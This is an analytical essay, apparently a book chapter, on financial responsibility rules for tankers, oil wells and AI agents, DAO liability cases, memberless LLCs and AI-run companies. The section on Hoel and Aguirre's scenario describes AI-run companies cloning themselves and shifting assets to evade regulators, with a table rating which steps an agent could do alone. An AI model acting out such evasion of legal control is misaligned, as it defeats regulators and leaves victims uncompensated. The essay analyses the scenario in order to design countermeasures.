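Veil piercing, voidable transfer claims and ownership registers help victims look for money after an accident, but they fail if no money is left. A financial responsibility rule bars people from a risky activity until they prove that money or insurance is available to pay for any harm. A victim who can collect from an insurer has much less need to know who owns the company that caused the accident. Oil tankers have sailed under such a rule for about fifty years, and oil wells in Texas provide some of the best evidence of how such rules affect safety.

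### One ship to a company

Tanker owners commonly put each ship in a separate company. The company's only substantial asset is the ship, which may have sunk by the time anyone makes a claim. The structure also protects the rest of the fleet, because in many countries a creditor can have a court seize either the ship that did the damage or another ship with the same owner. After the Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and polluted beaches in England and France, Britain seized a sister ship at Singapore, and the owners eventually paid £3 million. If each ship had belonged to its own company, Britain would have had no sister ship to seize.

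One-ship companies are especially common in the shadow fleet. These tankers carry sanctioned oil, mostly from Russia, Iran and Venezuela, while hiding their ownership or movements. (Re)in Asia's *dark fleet risks continue to grow amid sanctions and tariff pressures* (2025) put this fleet at 978 tankers, or 18.5% of the world market. Of the owners that joined since 2022, 81% were newly formed companies and 94% had a single ship.

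### What a tanker must show at the port

The Torrey Canyon spill led to the Civil Liability Convention of 1969, which governments replaced with a stronger version in 1992. The convention makes a tanker's registered owner strictly liable for oil pollution, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. Claimants can find the registered owner's name in the ship's papers, so they don't have to trace the beneficial owner. In return, the convention blocks most claims against the crew, the manager and the charterer (the firm that hires the ship).

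It also caps the owner's liability by the ship's size. The cap is in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth roughly $1.40. A ship of up to 5,000 gross tons has a cap of 4.51 million SDR, and each further ton adds 631 SDR, up to a maximum of 89.77 million. For a tanker of 60,000 gross tons:

4.51 million + 55,000 × 631 = 39.2 million SDR, or about $55 million

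The owner loses the cap only if it caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that the damage would probably result. Above the cap, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay up to a higher limit, using levies on companies that receive oil by sea.

A ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or other security up to its liability cap, and victims can sue the insurer directly. A government checks the cover and issues a certificate. Member states must ensure that every such tanker entering or leaving their ports has cover, even if it is registered in a country outside the convention. A port that finds no valid certificate can turn the ship away or detain it.

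The United States never joined the international convention on oil spill liability. After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska, it passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes a ship's operator liable as well as its owner. Most ships over 300 gross tons need a certificate of financial responsibility from the Coast Guard, which can refuse entry to a ship without one. The American liability caps also rise with tonnage, but owners and operators lose them more easily than under the convention, since gross negligence or a breach of a federal safety rule is enough.

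Both systems allow a company to own just one ship, but require proof that funds are available to pay claims up to the cap. The port checks that proof and can ignore the chain of companies behind the ship.

### How the shadow fleet gets past

A certificate is only as good as the insurer and the government behind it. *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (IOPC Funds, 2026) estimated the shadow fleet at 600 to 1,100 vessels. An international shipping database listed about 520 vessels as falsely flagged, meaning that they claimed a registration the country had never properly granted, so no real government stands behind their certificates. Of more than 1,000 ships under sanctions, over 800 had no confirmed insurance, according to S&P figures in India Seatrade News, though some may have cover that outsiders cannot verify. When the Kyiv School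 of Economics (2025) tried to check about 14,000 tankers, it listed 141 insurers that flag states recognised but found only 42 public databases.

A tanker can also load in Russia and unload in Asia without entering a Danish port, even though a spill on the way could pollute Danish beaches. Coastal states have begun to board and detain suspect ships at sea. Russia has responded by registering more of the fleet under its own flag, as RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* describes. Russian registration solves the false flag problem but doesn't show that the insurer will pay.

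Sanctions caused part of the trouble by stopping many established insurers from covering ships that carry Russian crude. The ships' owners then found other insurers or went without insurance. Ian Ralby, a maritime security consultant quoted in Insurance Business' *More sanctions, more risk for carriers*, said of the sanctions, "They put them out of legitimate business."

In January 2026 two loaded tankers from the shadow fleet got into difficulty in the Mediterranean, one sailing under a false flag and with no clear owner. Tugs prevented a likely disaster. If the oil had spilled, the IOPC Funds might have had to pay what the owner and insurer did not. Law-abiding oil importers would then have paid to compensate the victims, and the owner would have saved the cost of insurance and of the maintenance an insurer might have demanded.

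### A bond for every well in Texas

The tanker rules show how states can enforce proof of funds, but not how much safer it makes an industry. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured this for oil and gas wells. An operator is supposed to seal a well when it stops producing, because an open well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. An operator that goes bankrupt leaves the job to the state, and the well becomes an orphan. In the online appendix, Boomhower estimates the damage from one orphan well at about $120,000, though this rough figure depends heavily on the assumed risk to groundwater. More than two-fifths of Texas operators took in less than $120,000 in a year.

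In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond or similar security. Under a bond, a financial firm called a surety promises to pay the state if the operator does not clean up, and can then demand the money back from the operator. Starting in March 2002, each operator had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence. Regulators had assigned the renewal months long before, so some firms needed a bond almost a year earlier than others through no choice of their own. This let Boomhower compare the output of bonded and unbonded firms in the same month, when both faced the same oil price.

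| Outcome | Change | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the smallest 80% of firms | Down about 5% | Firms not yet bonded |
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving the industry | 16.5% to 28.3% | The year before the rule |
| Largest fifth of firms leaving the industry | 7.0% to 7.1% | The year before the rule |
| Orphan wells left by departing firms | About 16 a month to 3 | Before the bonds took effect |
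| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 23% | Before the law passed |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) | Down 69% | Before the law passed |

Most of the small firms' lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The small firms' more productive leases changed hands about three times as often as usual, so Texas kept much of its oil production while losing some of its worst operators. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell among small drillers but not among large ones, as Shavell's model predicts, because large firms already had enough to lose.

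The results on orphan wells and departures are the most convincing, because both changed sharply when the bonds took effect, mainly among small firms. The blowout figure is less certain because blowouts are rare, records are hard to match to particular firms, and the fall shrinks to 51% when Boomhower uses neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. Other safety improvements in Texas could also explain part of the fall.

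These effects came from fairly small bonds. An operator with up to ten wells could satisfy the rule with a $25,000 bond, while sealing a single well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A modest bond can still drive out a bad operator that no surety will back, but it cannot pay for many wells. Cowan (2026) reported in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* that the bill for dealing with the state's orphan wells had reached a record $202 million by May 2026. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that bonds were too small to cover the average orphan well in 11 of the 13 states compared.

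Owners can also sell a well before the cleanup is due. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to firms with less revenue. Wells that changed hands were then less likely to be sealed. New Mexico and Utah tightened their bonding rules in 2026, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

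### When compulsory insurance makes firms careful

Shavell showed that compulsory insurance can make a thinly funded firm careful only if the insurer can observe the firm's care and set the premium accordingly. The table applies this condition to the earlier firm, which can spend $300,000 a year to cut its chance of a $10 million accident from 10% to 2%. It assumes strict liability and fair premiums.

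| Firm's assets | Compulsory cover | Can the insurer see care? | What care saves the firm | Does it take care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | None | – | $80,000 | No |
| $1 million | $2 million | Yes | $240,000 | No |
| $1 million | $10 million | Yes | $800,000 | Yes |
| $1 million | $10 million | No | $0 | No |
| $5 million | None | – | $400,000 | Yes |
| $5 million | $10 million | No | $0 | No |

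A low limit on cover leaves the poor firm careless even if the insurer is perfectly informed. In this example, the firm's assets and cover must together exceed $3.75 million before taking care is worth its cost to the firm. Full cover from an insurer that cannot see how careful a firm is has a worse result, because it makes the $5 million firm careless too. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting the business, refusing bad risks and making the policyholder bear part of each loss. A surety's right to recover its money from the operator limits moral hazard in a similar way.

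When the $1 million firm is fully insured and its care is observable, it bears the full $500,000 a year that the activity costs, so it no longer takes on work worth less than that. A rule requiring it to hold $10 million of its own would shut it out, however valuable the work. Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances*, adds that minimum asset rules are worthwhile only when the victims are strangers to the firm rather than its customers.

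The choice also depends on whether care reduces the likelihood of an accident or its size. In Shavell's model, injurers can reduce the likelihood. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh instead assumed that injurers can reduce the size, and found that a complete ban on judgment-proof injurers could then be best. An AI agent's principal can do both, by testing the agent to make errors rarer and setting a spending limit to make them smaller.

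Insurance also fails when many policyholders have accidents at the same time. Suppose 1,000 careful firms each pay the $200,000 premium, which gives the insurer $200 million a year. If their accidents are independent, about 20 firms will have one each year, with claims of about $200 million. If all 1,000 depend on the same faulty part, there is a 2% chance of $10 billion in claims in a year, which would make the insurer judgment-proof. Agents built on the same AI model could fail together too.

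*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews evidence from several industries and finds it mixed. Compulsory insurance seems to reduce large, rare pollution accidents, such as leaks from underground tanks, but insurance for small, frequent pollution has sometimes increased it. An insurer can cut its costs without preventing any harm, for instance by hiring lawyers who keep damaging evidence hidden. Trout thinks strict liability gives insurers fewer ways to do this. A large corporate group can often meet an insurance requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, so no outsider has money at stake.

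### Insuring AI agents in 2026

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they often covered its mistakes by default. Insurers are now withdrawing some of that cover. In January 2026 the company that drafts standard American liability policies introduced an optional clause excluding injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates the insurers' worry with a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. The heater shop could similarly sell many faulty heaters from one bad batch. If its policy contained the exclusion, the insurer might refuse to pay for the burnt house because an agent had chosen the supplier.

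The change is uneven. Most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September 2026, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most businesses have not bought a dedicated AI policy and many have lost cover without knowing it.

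Dedicated AI insurance exists. Armilla (2026), which sells it with backing from underwriters at the Lloyd's market in London, raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January and covers autonomous agents. That would easily pay for a burnt house, but it would be far less than the damage from an agent that disabled a hospital network.

Insurers have little loss history on which to base prices. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits that hardly included businesses that only use AI. Li, an actuary, says that agents leave sparse records and may behave differently when given the same task twice. Insurers may also disagree about whose policy should pay. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* gives the example of a business that blames the developer,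 while the developer says the business set the agent up wrongly.

Insurers can watch software continuously, which gives it one advantage over an oil well. A startup called Harbor plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block dangerous actions and cover the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing cover from records of what agents do. If these methods work, they would meet Shavell's condition unusually well. The insurer would still need to know when the owner switched agents or changed an agent's instructions.

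### Who should have to insure?

Trout would make insurance compulsory only for the few companies that develop the most advanced AI. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for catastrophes from a highly rated insurer, which could not be a captive (an insurer owned by the company it covers). Ordinary insurers would probably refuse, so he suggests that the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Failing that, he suggests that the government force insurers to share the risk. Trout works for an AI insurance company that would gain from wider demand for cover, although his proposal favours a single specialised insurer over an open market.

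He opposes a broad requirement on everyone who uses AI because insurers make less effort with small policyholders. That worry is reasonable, but small operators with small bonds improved the most in Texas, which is evidence against treating it as decisive. His proposal would also leave out thinly funded companies that run ordinary agents. Other scholars propose compulsory insurance and guarantee funds for autonomous systems generally. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone invites moral hazard unless liability depends on whether people checked the agent's limits and how it behaved in use.

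### Where could an uninsured agent be turned away?

An oil tanker needs a port, and an oil well operator in Texas needs a licence. An AI agent has no single equivalent requirement, but it usually depends on someone who could ask for proof of insurance before dealing with it.

Business customers are the closest equivalent to a port today. Armilla markets its policy to companies whose customers require AI cover. A large retailer could refuse orders from an uninsured agent, as it might require a builder to show an insurance certificate before starting work. But customers who demand cover for harm to themselves have little reason to demand it for outsiders, such as a person whose house burns down.

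A company register could check for cover at formation, but it would miss an agent whose owner never forms a company, and a policy could lapse the next day. The business that supplies the AI model could check for cover more often and cut off any agent without it. An owner who runs a downloaded model would avoid that check.

Banks and payment companies are better placed to check for insurance, because most agents that trade have to pay somebody. The big American banks already refuse to let outside agents move money, and they could make an exception for agents with valid insurance. The payment company would need to confirm the policy with the insurer electronically, check that it covered the agent's current work, and stop payments when the policy lapsed. As the tanker convention does, a law could also let victims sue the insurer directly, without first pursuing a company that has no money.

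Payment checks would miss harm that involves no payment, such as the hacked fitness-class booking. They would also fail if agents could easily switch to a foreign payment service that accepted any certificate. Regulators would therefore have to require insurance, approve the insurers, and stop domestic banks from accepting payments through services that did not verify certificates.

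## Organisations run by software: from DAOs to a company formed by an AI agent

Bonds, port checks and insurance certificates usually begin with a named company. In the early 2020s several cryptocurrency businesses tried to operate without one by organising as decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that pools money and makes decisions through votes and computer code, which runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep at once. Anyone who buys the group's tokens can propose an action, such as hiring a programmer, and vote on other people's proposals. DAOs typically have no directors or registration, so an injured customer may not know whom to sue.

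### Going without a company

Kyle Kistner and Tom Bean ran a service for lending and trading cryptocurrency through an LLC called bZeroX. (An LLC, or limited liability company, protects its owners, called members, much as a corporation protects its shareholders, but with fewer formalities.) In August 2021 they transferred the service, which then held $80 million in assets, to a DAO and dissolved the LLC. Kistner said on a public call that when regulators asked the founders to comply, the founders would be unable to do anything because "we've given it all to the community."

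That November a hacker emailed one of the DAO's developers a Word document with malware hidden in it. The malware exposed the developer's private key, which the hacker used to take about $55 million of users' money from two blockchains. Users on a third blockchain lost nothing, because the DAO had finished its security work there. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but victims alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen of them, who had lost $1.7 million in total, sued for negligence.

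In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the defendants asked the US District Court for the Southern District of California to dismiss the case. The judge took the allegations as true and considered whether the token holders could be partners. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership." The holders plausibly fitted this description because they could vote on how to spend the DAO's money, and even to pay it out to themselves.

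A partnership has no owner shielding. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts, although a partner who pays can ask the others to contribute. Suppose the DAO had nothing left after the theft and one holder had 1% of the tokens. If the DAO had been an LLC, that holder would have lost only the tokens. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's proportional rule, the holder would also have owed $550,000. As a partner, the holder could have owed all $55 million.

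The defendants called this a "radical expansion" of partnership law. The judge replied that the founders could have registered the DAO as an LLC and had chosen not to. Their old LLCs did not protect them, because the victims were suing them as partners in the DAO and so did not need to pierce the LLCs' veil. The defendants also relied on the website's terms of use, much as English companies once relied on waivers in their contracts. But the link to the terms was in small type at the bottom of the homepage, under at least eighteen other links, and the judge held that the terms did not bind the users.

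### A lawsuit delivered by chat box

By then the DAO had encouraged its users to move to a successor, the Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the Ooki DAO for operating an illegal trading platform. The DAO had no office or officers to receive the papers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) accepted this method in October. Four outside groups objected, among them the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023). Judge William Orrick heard them and confirmed in December that the CFTC had served the DAO properly, as Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC’s Service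 of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) reports.

Nobody came forward to defend the DAO, probably because anyone who appeared in court would have shown that they were a member and might have become personally liable. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto firm Grayscale, gave this reason in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. The DAO lost by default in June 2023. CFTC (2023) announced a penalty of $643,542 (the statutory $214,514 for each of three violations), permanent trading and registration bans, and an order for web hosts and domain registrars to take down the website. Baker McKenzie's *Court holds DAO may be sued as person* (2023) notes that closing the website may have been the only way to make the ban effective.

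The CFTC therefore had little trouble winning a judgment against an organisation with no address. Enforcing it was harder, because no court order can delete a program from a public blockchain. The court had to work through people and firms it could find, such as the companies that hosted the website. In a separate order, the CFTC had also held the two founders liable for any debts arising from the DAO's violations.

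### Which token holders are partners?

Lido DAO is a much larger organisation. It pools customers' ether, a cryptocurrency, so that they can earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain, and keeps 5% of the rewards. According to the complaint in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), it handled more than $30 billion at a time and had over 70 employees. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued, arguing that the tokens were securities that Lido should have registered.

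One founder lived in Cyprus and another in the Cocos Islands, and nobody seemed to know where the third was. So Samuels also sued four investment firms, arguing that they were Lido's partners. A company called Dolphin CL asked the judge to dismiss the claim against Lido, saying Lido was only software that anybody could run. Judge Vince Chhabria answered that Lido's alleged actions were those "of an entity run by people". It had a payroll and a treasury, and its token holders voted on what to do.

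The judge kept three of the four firms in the case. Paradigm had bought 10% of the tokens and allegedly guided Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly had voted its tokens in favour of a sale of more tokens to Dragonfly. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint showed little more than that it had bought tokens.

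In *Sarcuni* anyone who held a token could be a partner, whereas Samuels, in the Lido case, argued only that the partners were those able to take a meaningful part in running the business. The court dismissed Robot Ventures from the Lido case even though it had bought tokens, so critics quoted by DL News overstated the ruling when they said that even posting in a forum might make someone a partner. But Judge Chhabria left open whether the evidence would show a wider partnership, perhaps including all token holders. Both rulings decided only that the cases could go ahead.

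The narrower test has the same drawback as *Bestfoods*. Investors look like partners if they study proposals and vote against careless ones, but not if they buy the same number of tokens and ignore the proposals. The people with the most money at stake will do the least to prevent the next theft if investors respond by staying out of governance.

An AI agent cannot itself be a partner, because no AI system yet has legal personhood, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out. But if two friends set up an agent to trade for them both and never form a company, they would probably be partners. Each could then owe the full amount due to anyone the agent harmed, just as a sole trader would. The obvious precaution is to register an LLC first, which costs very little. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands now also let DAOs register as LLCs.

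### Can an LLC have no members?

Dolphin's argument failed because people were plainly running Lido. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone could use an American LLC to put software in control with no humans left inside the company. The method has four steps:

1. A woman forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's private rulebook, which commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
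3. She transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. She resigns, so the company has no members.

The program still has no legal rights of its own, but it controls a company that can own property, make contracts and sue. The company could also form more LLCs and put other programs in charge of them. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) recounts that Bayern compared legal personhood to fire, because anyone who has it can pass it on.

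The last step is the doubtful one, because under the uniform statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change, since it is not on the statute's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. In case a court disagrees, he suggests that the founder could set up two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would then always have a member, though not a human one.

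Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would not accept this. He read the statutes as tolerating an LLC without members only temporarily, for example while a dead owner's heirs decide what to do. He thought a judge would interpret the rules in light of that purpose and would not infer that a legislature had given legal powers to software without mentioning it.

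Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that Scherer overestimated how easily anyone could challenge a structure that complies with the statute. He also thought judges would struggle to decide which companies were forbidden, because it is hard to say how much human attention would be enough. Many owners already leave their companies to follow standing instructions, and some companies make thousands of automatic decisions for each one a human makes.

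The DAO rulings give both Scherer and Bayern some support. Two judges refused to let people escape liability by pointing to software, as Scherer would expect. But one of those judges also treated an LLC as the proper way to get limited liability, and American courts have long let people form companies for that purpose, as Judge Fuld did for William Carlton. The text of the uniform statute favours Bayern on the 90-day rule, but it is much less certain that a judge would follow the text to such a strange result.

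A founder would also need a reason to give money to a company she no longer owned. She could still profit by licensing the program to the company for a fee that takes most of its income, which would make her its creditor instead of its owner. But if she could still rewrite the program's instructions and used that control to commit a wrong, a court could treat her as an owner, as in Jason Glazier's case. She would be safer if she really gave up control, but then she could not stop the program if it did something she disliked.

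More simply, the founder can keep a member in name only, such as a paid nominee who never intervenes, and let the program run the company. This gives almost the same result without any dispute over the statute.

### Why LoPucki expected criminals to go first

LoPucki accepted Bayern's reading and thought the consequences would be dangerous. *Algorithmic Entities* defines its title term as legal entities with no human controller, and argues that four features of company law make them hard to stop. Software can lawfully control most kinds of entity in most countries, not just American LLCs. An entity can move quickly to another legal system to avoid the rules where it is. Governments, especially American states, do not know who controls the companies they register, so they cannot tell which have no human in charge. States also compete for registration fees, so a state that tightened its rules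 would mostly lose business to others.

The third feature has become more of a problem since 2018, because the United States created an ownership register and then exempted nearly every company from it. The fourth is harder to judge. LoPucki predicted a race "to no meaningful regulation at all", but European countries kept their registers, and tax havens tightened their checks under foreign pressure. Governments can resist the competition if enough of them act together or if a powerful one pressures the others.

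LoPucki expected these entities to do best in crime, and cited a commentator who had suggested a brokerage for assassins. A human who runs a fraud wants extra pay for the risk of prison. If the chance of conviction is 10% a year and the fraudster would accept a prison term for $1 million, the risk adds $100,000 a year to the cost of the business. Software can't be imprisoned, so it can run the fraud for less. Human managers of a lawful business don't face this risk, so an AI manager there has to compete on ordinary ability.

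The argument is convincing about the manager but less so about everybody else. Somebody normally receives the proceeds of a fraud, and that person can still go to prison if investigators trace the money. If nobody receives the proceeds, few people have a reason to set up the fraud. That leaves founders who want to cause harm more than to make money, such as terrorists, whom LoPucki also had in mind, and founders who lose control of a program they meant to use lawfully.

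### What Manfred did in May 2026

ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a company without any direct instruction to do so. JBizNews identifies the company as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio. Claw Times (2026) reports that Manfred completed the federal form for an employer's tax number, received it within seconds, opened an insured bank account, and created a wallet for more than 30 cryptocurrencies. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, said that, to ClawBank's knowledge, no AI agent had done this before. These accounts all come from ClawBank, which had a product to promote.

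Accounts of the company's formation disagree about how much a human did. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) says nobody typed the answers into the tax agency's website and repeats Conder's phrase "zero-human company". Claw Times says American law lets an agent incorporate as long as a human co-signs the initial filing. The blog Rentier Digital says Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor and would be liable for its broken contracts and torts.

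Two legal requirements make it likely that a company's papers will name a human. The tax form generally has to identify a "responsible party", who must be a human with a taxpayer number, and an American bank needs a named human manager. Manfred could fill in both forms, but it could not be the responsible party or the manager. Software also cannot own a company, so Claw Times is wrong that the LLC could "belong to the agent itself". Any member of Aineko must be a human or another legal entity.

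To a victim, the terms Conder signed matter more than who filled in the form. Co-signing a registration does not normally make anyone liable for a company's debts. A guarantee does, but usually only to the creditor it names, such as a bank. If Conder guaranteed only the bank account, a stranger whom Manfred harmed would have no claim under the guarantee. If he promised to pay for torts too, as Rentier Digital's account implies, the company offers strangers better protection than an ordinary LLC does. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill that would require this kind of backing from a human promoter with unlimited liability.

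Whatever Manfred did, agents can now handle most of the paperwork. *Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026) describes forming a Delaware LLC, opening its bank account, issuing a company card and sending an invoice in one conversation with Anthropic's model Claude, with Crawford answering the agent's questions. Meow, which published the account, sells banking for such businesses and has a reason to make the process sound easy. But Meow's *The One-Prompt Business* concedes that fully automated formation "doesn’t exist yet". It estimates that the agent does roughly 80% of the mental work, and says filing services still ask for human input.

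Luna, the agent that botched the staff schedule, has no company of its own. It runs a shop, Andon Market, for Andon Labs, a human-owned firm that tests AI agents in real businesses. Luna had spent weeks making decisions that affected employees and customers, whereas Manfred at first had a company but hardly any business.

A customer injured by something Luna ordered would still have the easier claim. Andon Labs chose the agent, gave it the shop and has a reputation to protect, so the customer can sue a known business with human managers. If Andon Labs moved the shop into a new LLC with $5,000, Luna could do the same work with the same independence, but the customer would be much worse off.

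### Thousands of companies that copy themselves

In December 2026 Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a scenario that combines Bayern's company with the asset transfers of a phoenix company. Markovic (2026) summarises the scenario in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. In it, thousands of AI-run companies, which Hoel and Aguirre call M-corps, register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges at once, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them.

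Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person controls many fake identities on a computer network. Here each identity would be a real company with the right to sue. Parts of the scenario are already possible, while others still need human help.

| Step | Does the law allow it? | Could an agent do it alone in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Form thousands of companies | Yes, if each filing meets the local rules | Mostly, though filing services still want human input |
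| Open an American bank account for each | Yes, with a named human | Only by deceiving the bank, but a crypto wallet needs no bank |
| Copy the agent into each company | Yes | Yes, if it runs on a downloaded model |
| File many court challenges at once | Yes, through a lawyer | No, though it could draft them |
| Move assets to a sister company to escape a claim | No, a court can undo it | Yes, within minutes |
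| Continue after a government dissolves one company | Yes, unless a court treats the group as one | Yes |

Registering the companies would be cheap. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes an estimate that some places can register an entity in an hour for $70, so a thousand would cost $70,000. Litigation would cost far more. A company can appear in an American federal court only through a licensed lawyer, who has to sign the papers and can face penalties for frivolous ones. If each case cost $5,000 (an invented figure), a thousand challenges would cost $5 million. The group would do better to bring a few good challenges and use the delay to move its money.

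Moving the money is the most realistic part of the scenario. A court can reverse the transfers, but the order is of little use if the cryptocurrency is in a wallet whose key only the software holds. No bank controls such a wallet and could obey a freezing order, so the regulator would have to wait until the group exchanged the coins for dollars or paid a supplier who could be found.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) takes a more relaxed view of AI-run companies, because governments can dissolve any company they create. That is a real difference between a company and a human being, but an American court cannot dissolve a company that the Marshall Islands created. It can ban the company from doing business in the United States, as Judge Orrick did with the Ooki DAO, and seize its property there. Dissolving one company also has no effect on its sister companies, which may have copies of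 the same software and most of the money.

Enterprise liability would be more useful here than it was to John Walkovszky, who wanted Carlton's personal wealth. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario there may be no owner with separate wealth, so combining the companies would reach everything the group has. There would probably be good evidence for combining them, since they would share software, instructions and perhaps a treasury. American injunctions can also bind others who knowingly act with the defendant, so a regulator would not always need a new case for each new company. Collecting money abroad would still depend on foreign courts.

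Hoel and Aguirre are right that prison cannot deter a company that has no humans in it. Such a company will break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. If the only sanction were a fine of $643,542, as in the Ooki case, and regulators caught one offender in five, the expected fine would be about $129,000, and any offence that earned more would be profitable. Proving a crime could also be difficult. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended, and without employees the evidence would be in the agents' reasoning logs, which could run to millions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read.

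But all the known cases from 2026 involve humans. Conder built Manfred's project, Andon Labs put Luna in charge of its shop, and Crawford told Claude which company to form. If one of these agents committed a crime, investigators would have somebody to question. A group with no humans behind it would have to pay for its own computing, keep its accounts open and satisfy each country's filing rules, perhaps for years. No agent is publicly known to have done all of this.

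The scenario would still work with humans involved, though. One person could secretly own the whole group and pay a nominee to sign each form. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have an identifiable human with real control, but admit they do not know how to stop people from selling their names to fill that role. Laws that deny legal personhood to AI would not help either, because each company would be an ordinary company run by software.

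## Delaware, Argentina and the state bans: three legislative answers to AI-run companies

Hoel and Aguirre want an identifiable human with real control behind every AI-run company. Officials in Delaware are instead considering letting an AI agent manage a company if the company's owner keeps enough money in it. A bill in Argentina would allow AI-run companies with no owners, while several American states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood.

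### A company with an AI agent as its manager

Delaware's plan began as a regulatory sandbox, which lets selected firms try something new for a limited time under relaxed rules. In July 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution to develop one (Delaware News, 2025). That summer Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez said an AI agent probably could not start an LLC in Delaware because of the "human touches" in the state's rules (Government Technology, *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*). In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Meyer replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware.

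The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which followed in June and is still a draft, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AIC has exactly one owner, called its member, and its manager is an AI agent that works without routine human supervision. The agent must make a signed record of every action it takes. The company, not the agent, owns the property and can sue or be sued.

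An AIC that loses its agent has 30 days to get another, and the member must run the business in the meantime. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, so Bayern's company with no members could not take this form. An AIC can run any lawful business except banking. When a reporter asked John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the principal drafter, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" but doubted that a company would do that in the real world.

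### How much money must it hold?

Section 81-102 sets five conditions for an AIC to be "adequately capitalized". It must be able to stay in business, pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for the work it does. Its assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash (excluding money pledged to a lender) or in securities it can quickly turn into cash.

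Suppose the minimum is $100,000. An AIC with $400,000 of assets, $120,000 of it in cash, and $250,000 of debts passes the asset test by $50,000 and the cash test by $20,000. If someone then brings a $60,000 claim, the company may fail the asset test, because contingent liabilities (debts that depend on an uncertain outcome) also count. The draft leaves it to accountants and judges to decide how much of an undecided claim to count.

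This is better than New York's old rule for taxis in two ways. Carlton could rely on the $10,000 of insurance that the law required, but an AIC's member could not rely on the minimum alone, because the company also needs enough capital for its particular business. The member's protection from liability also depends on the company's capital at the time of the harmful act. If an agent switched from greeting cards to heaters in an afternoon, the company would need enough capital for heaters that same afternoon.

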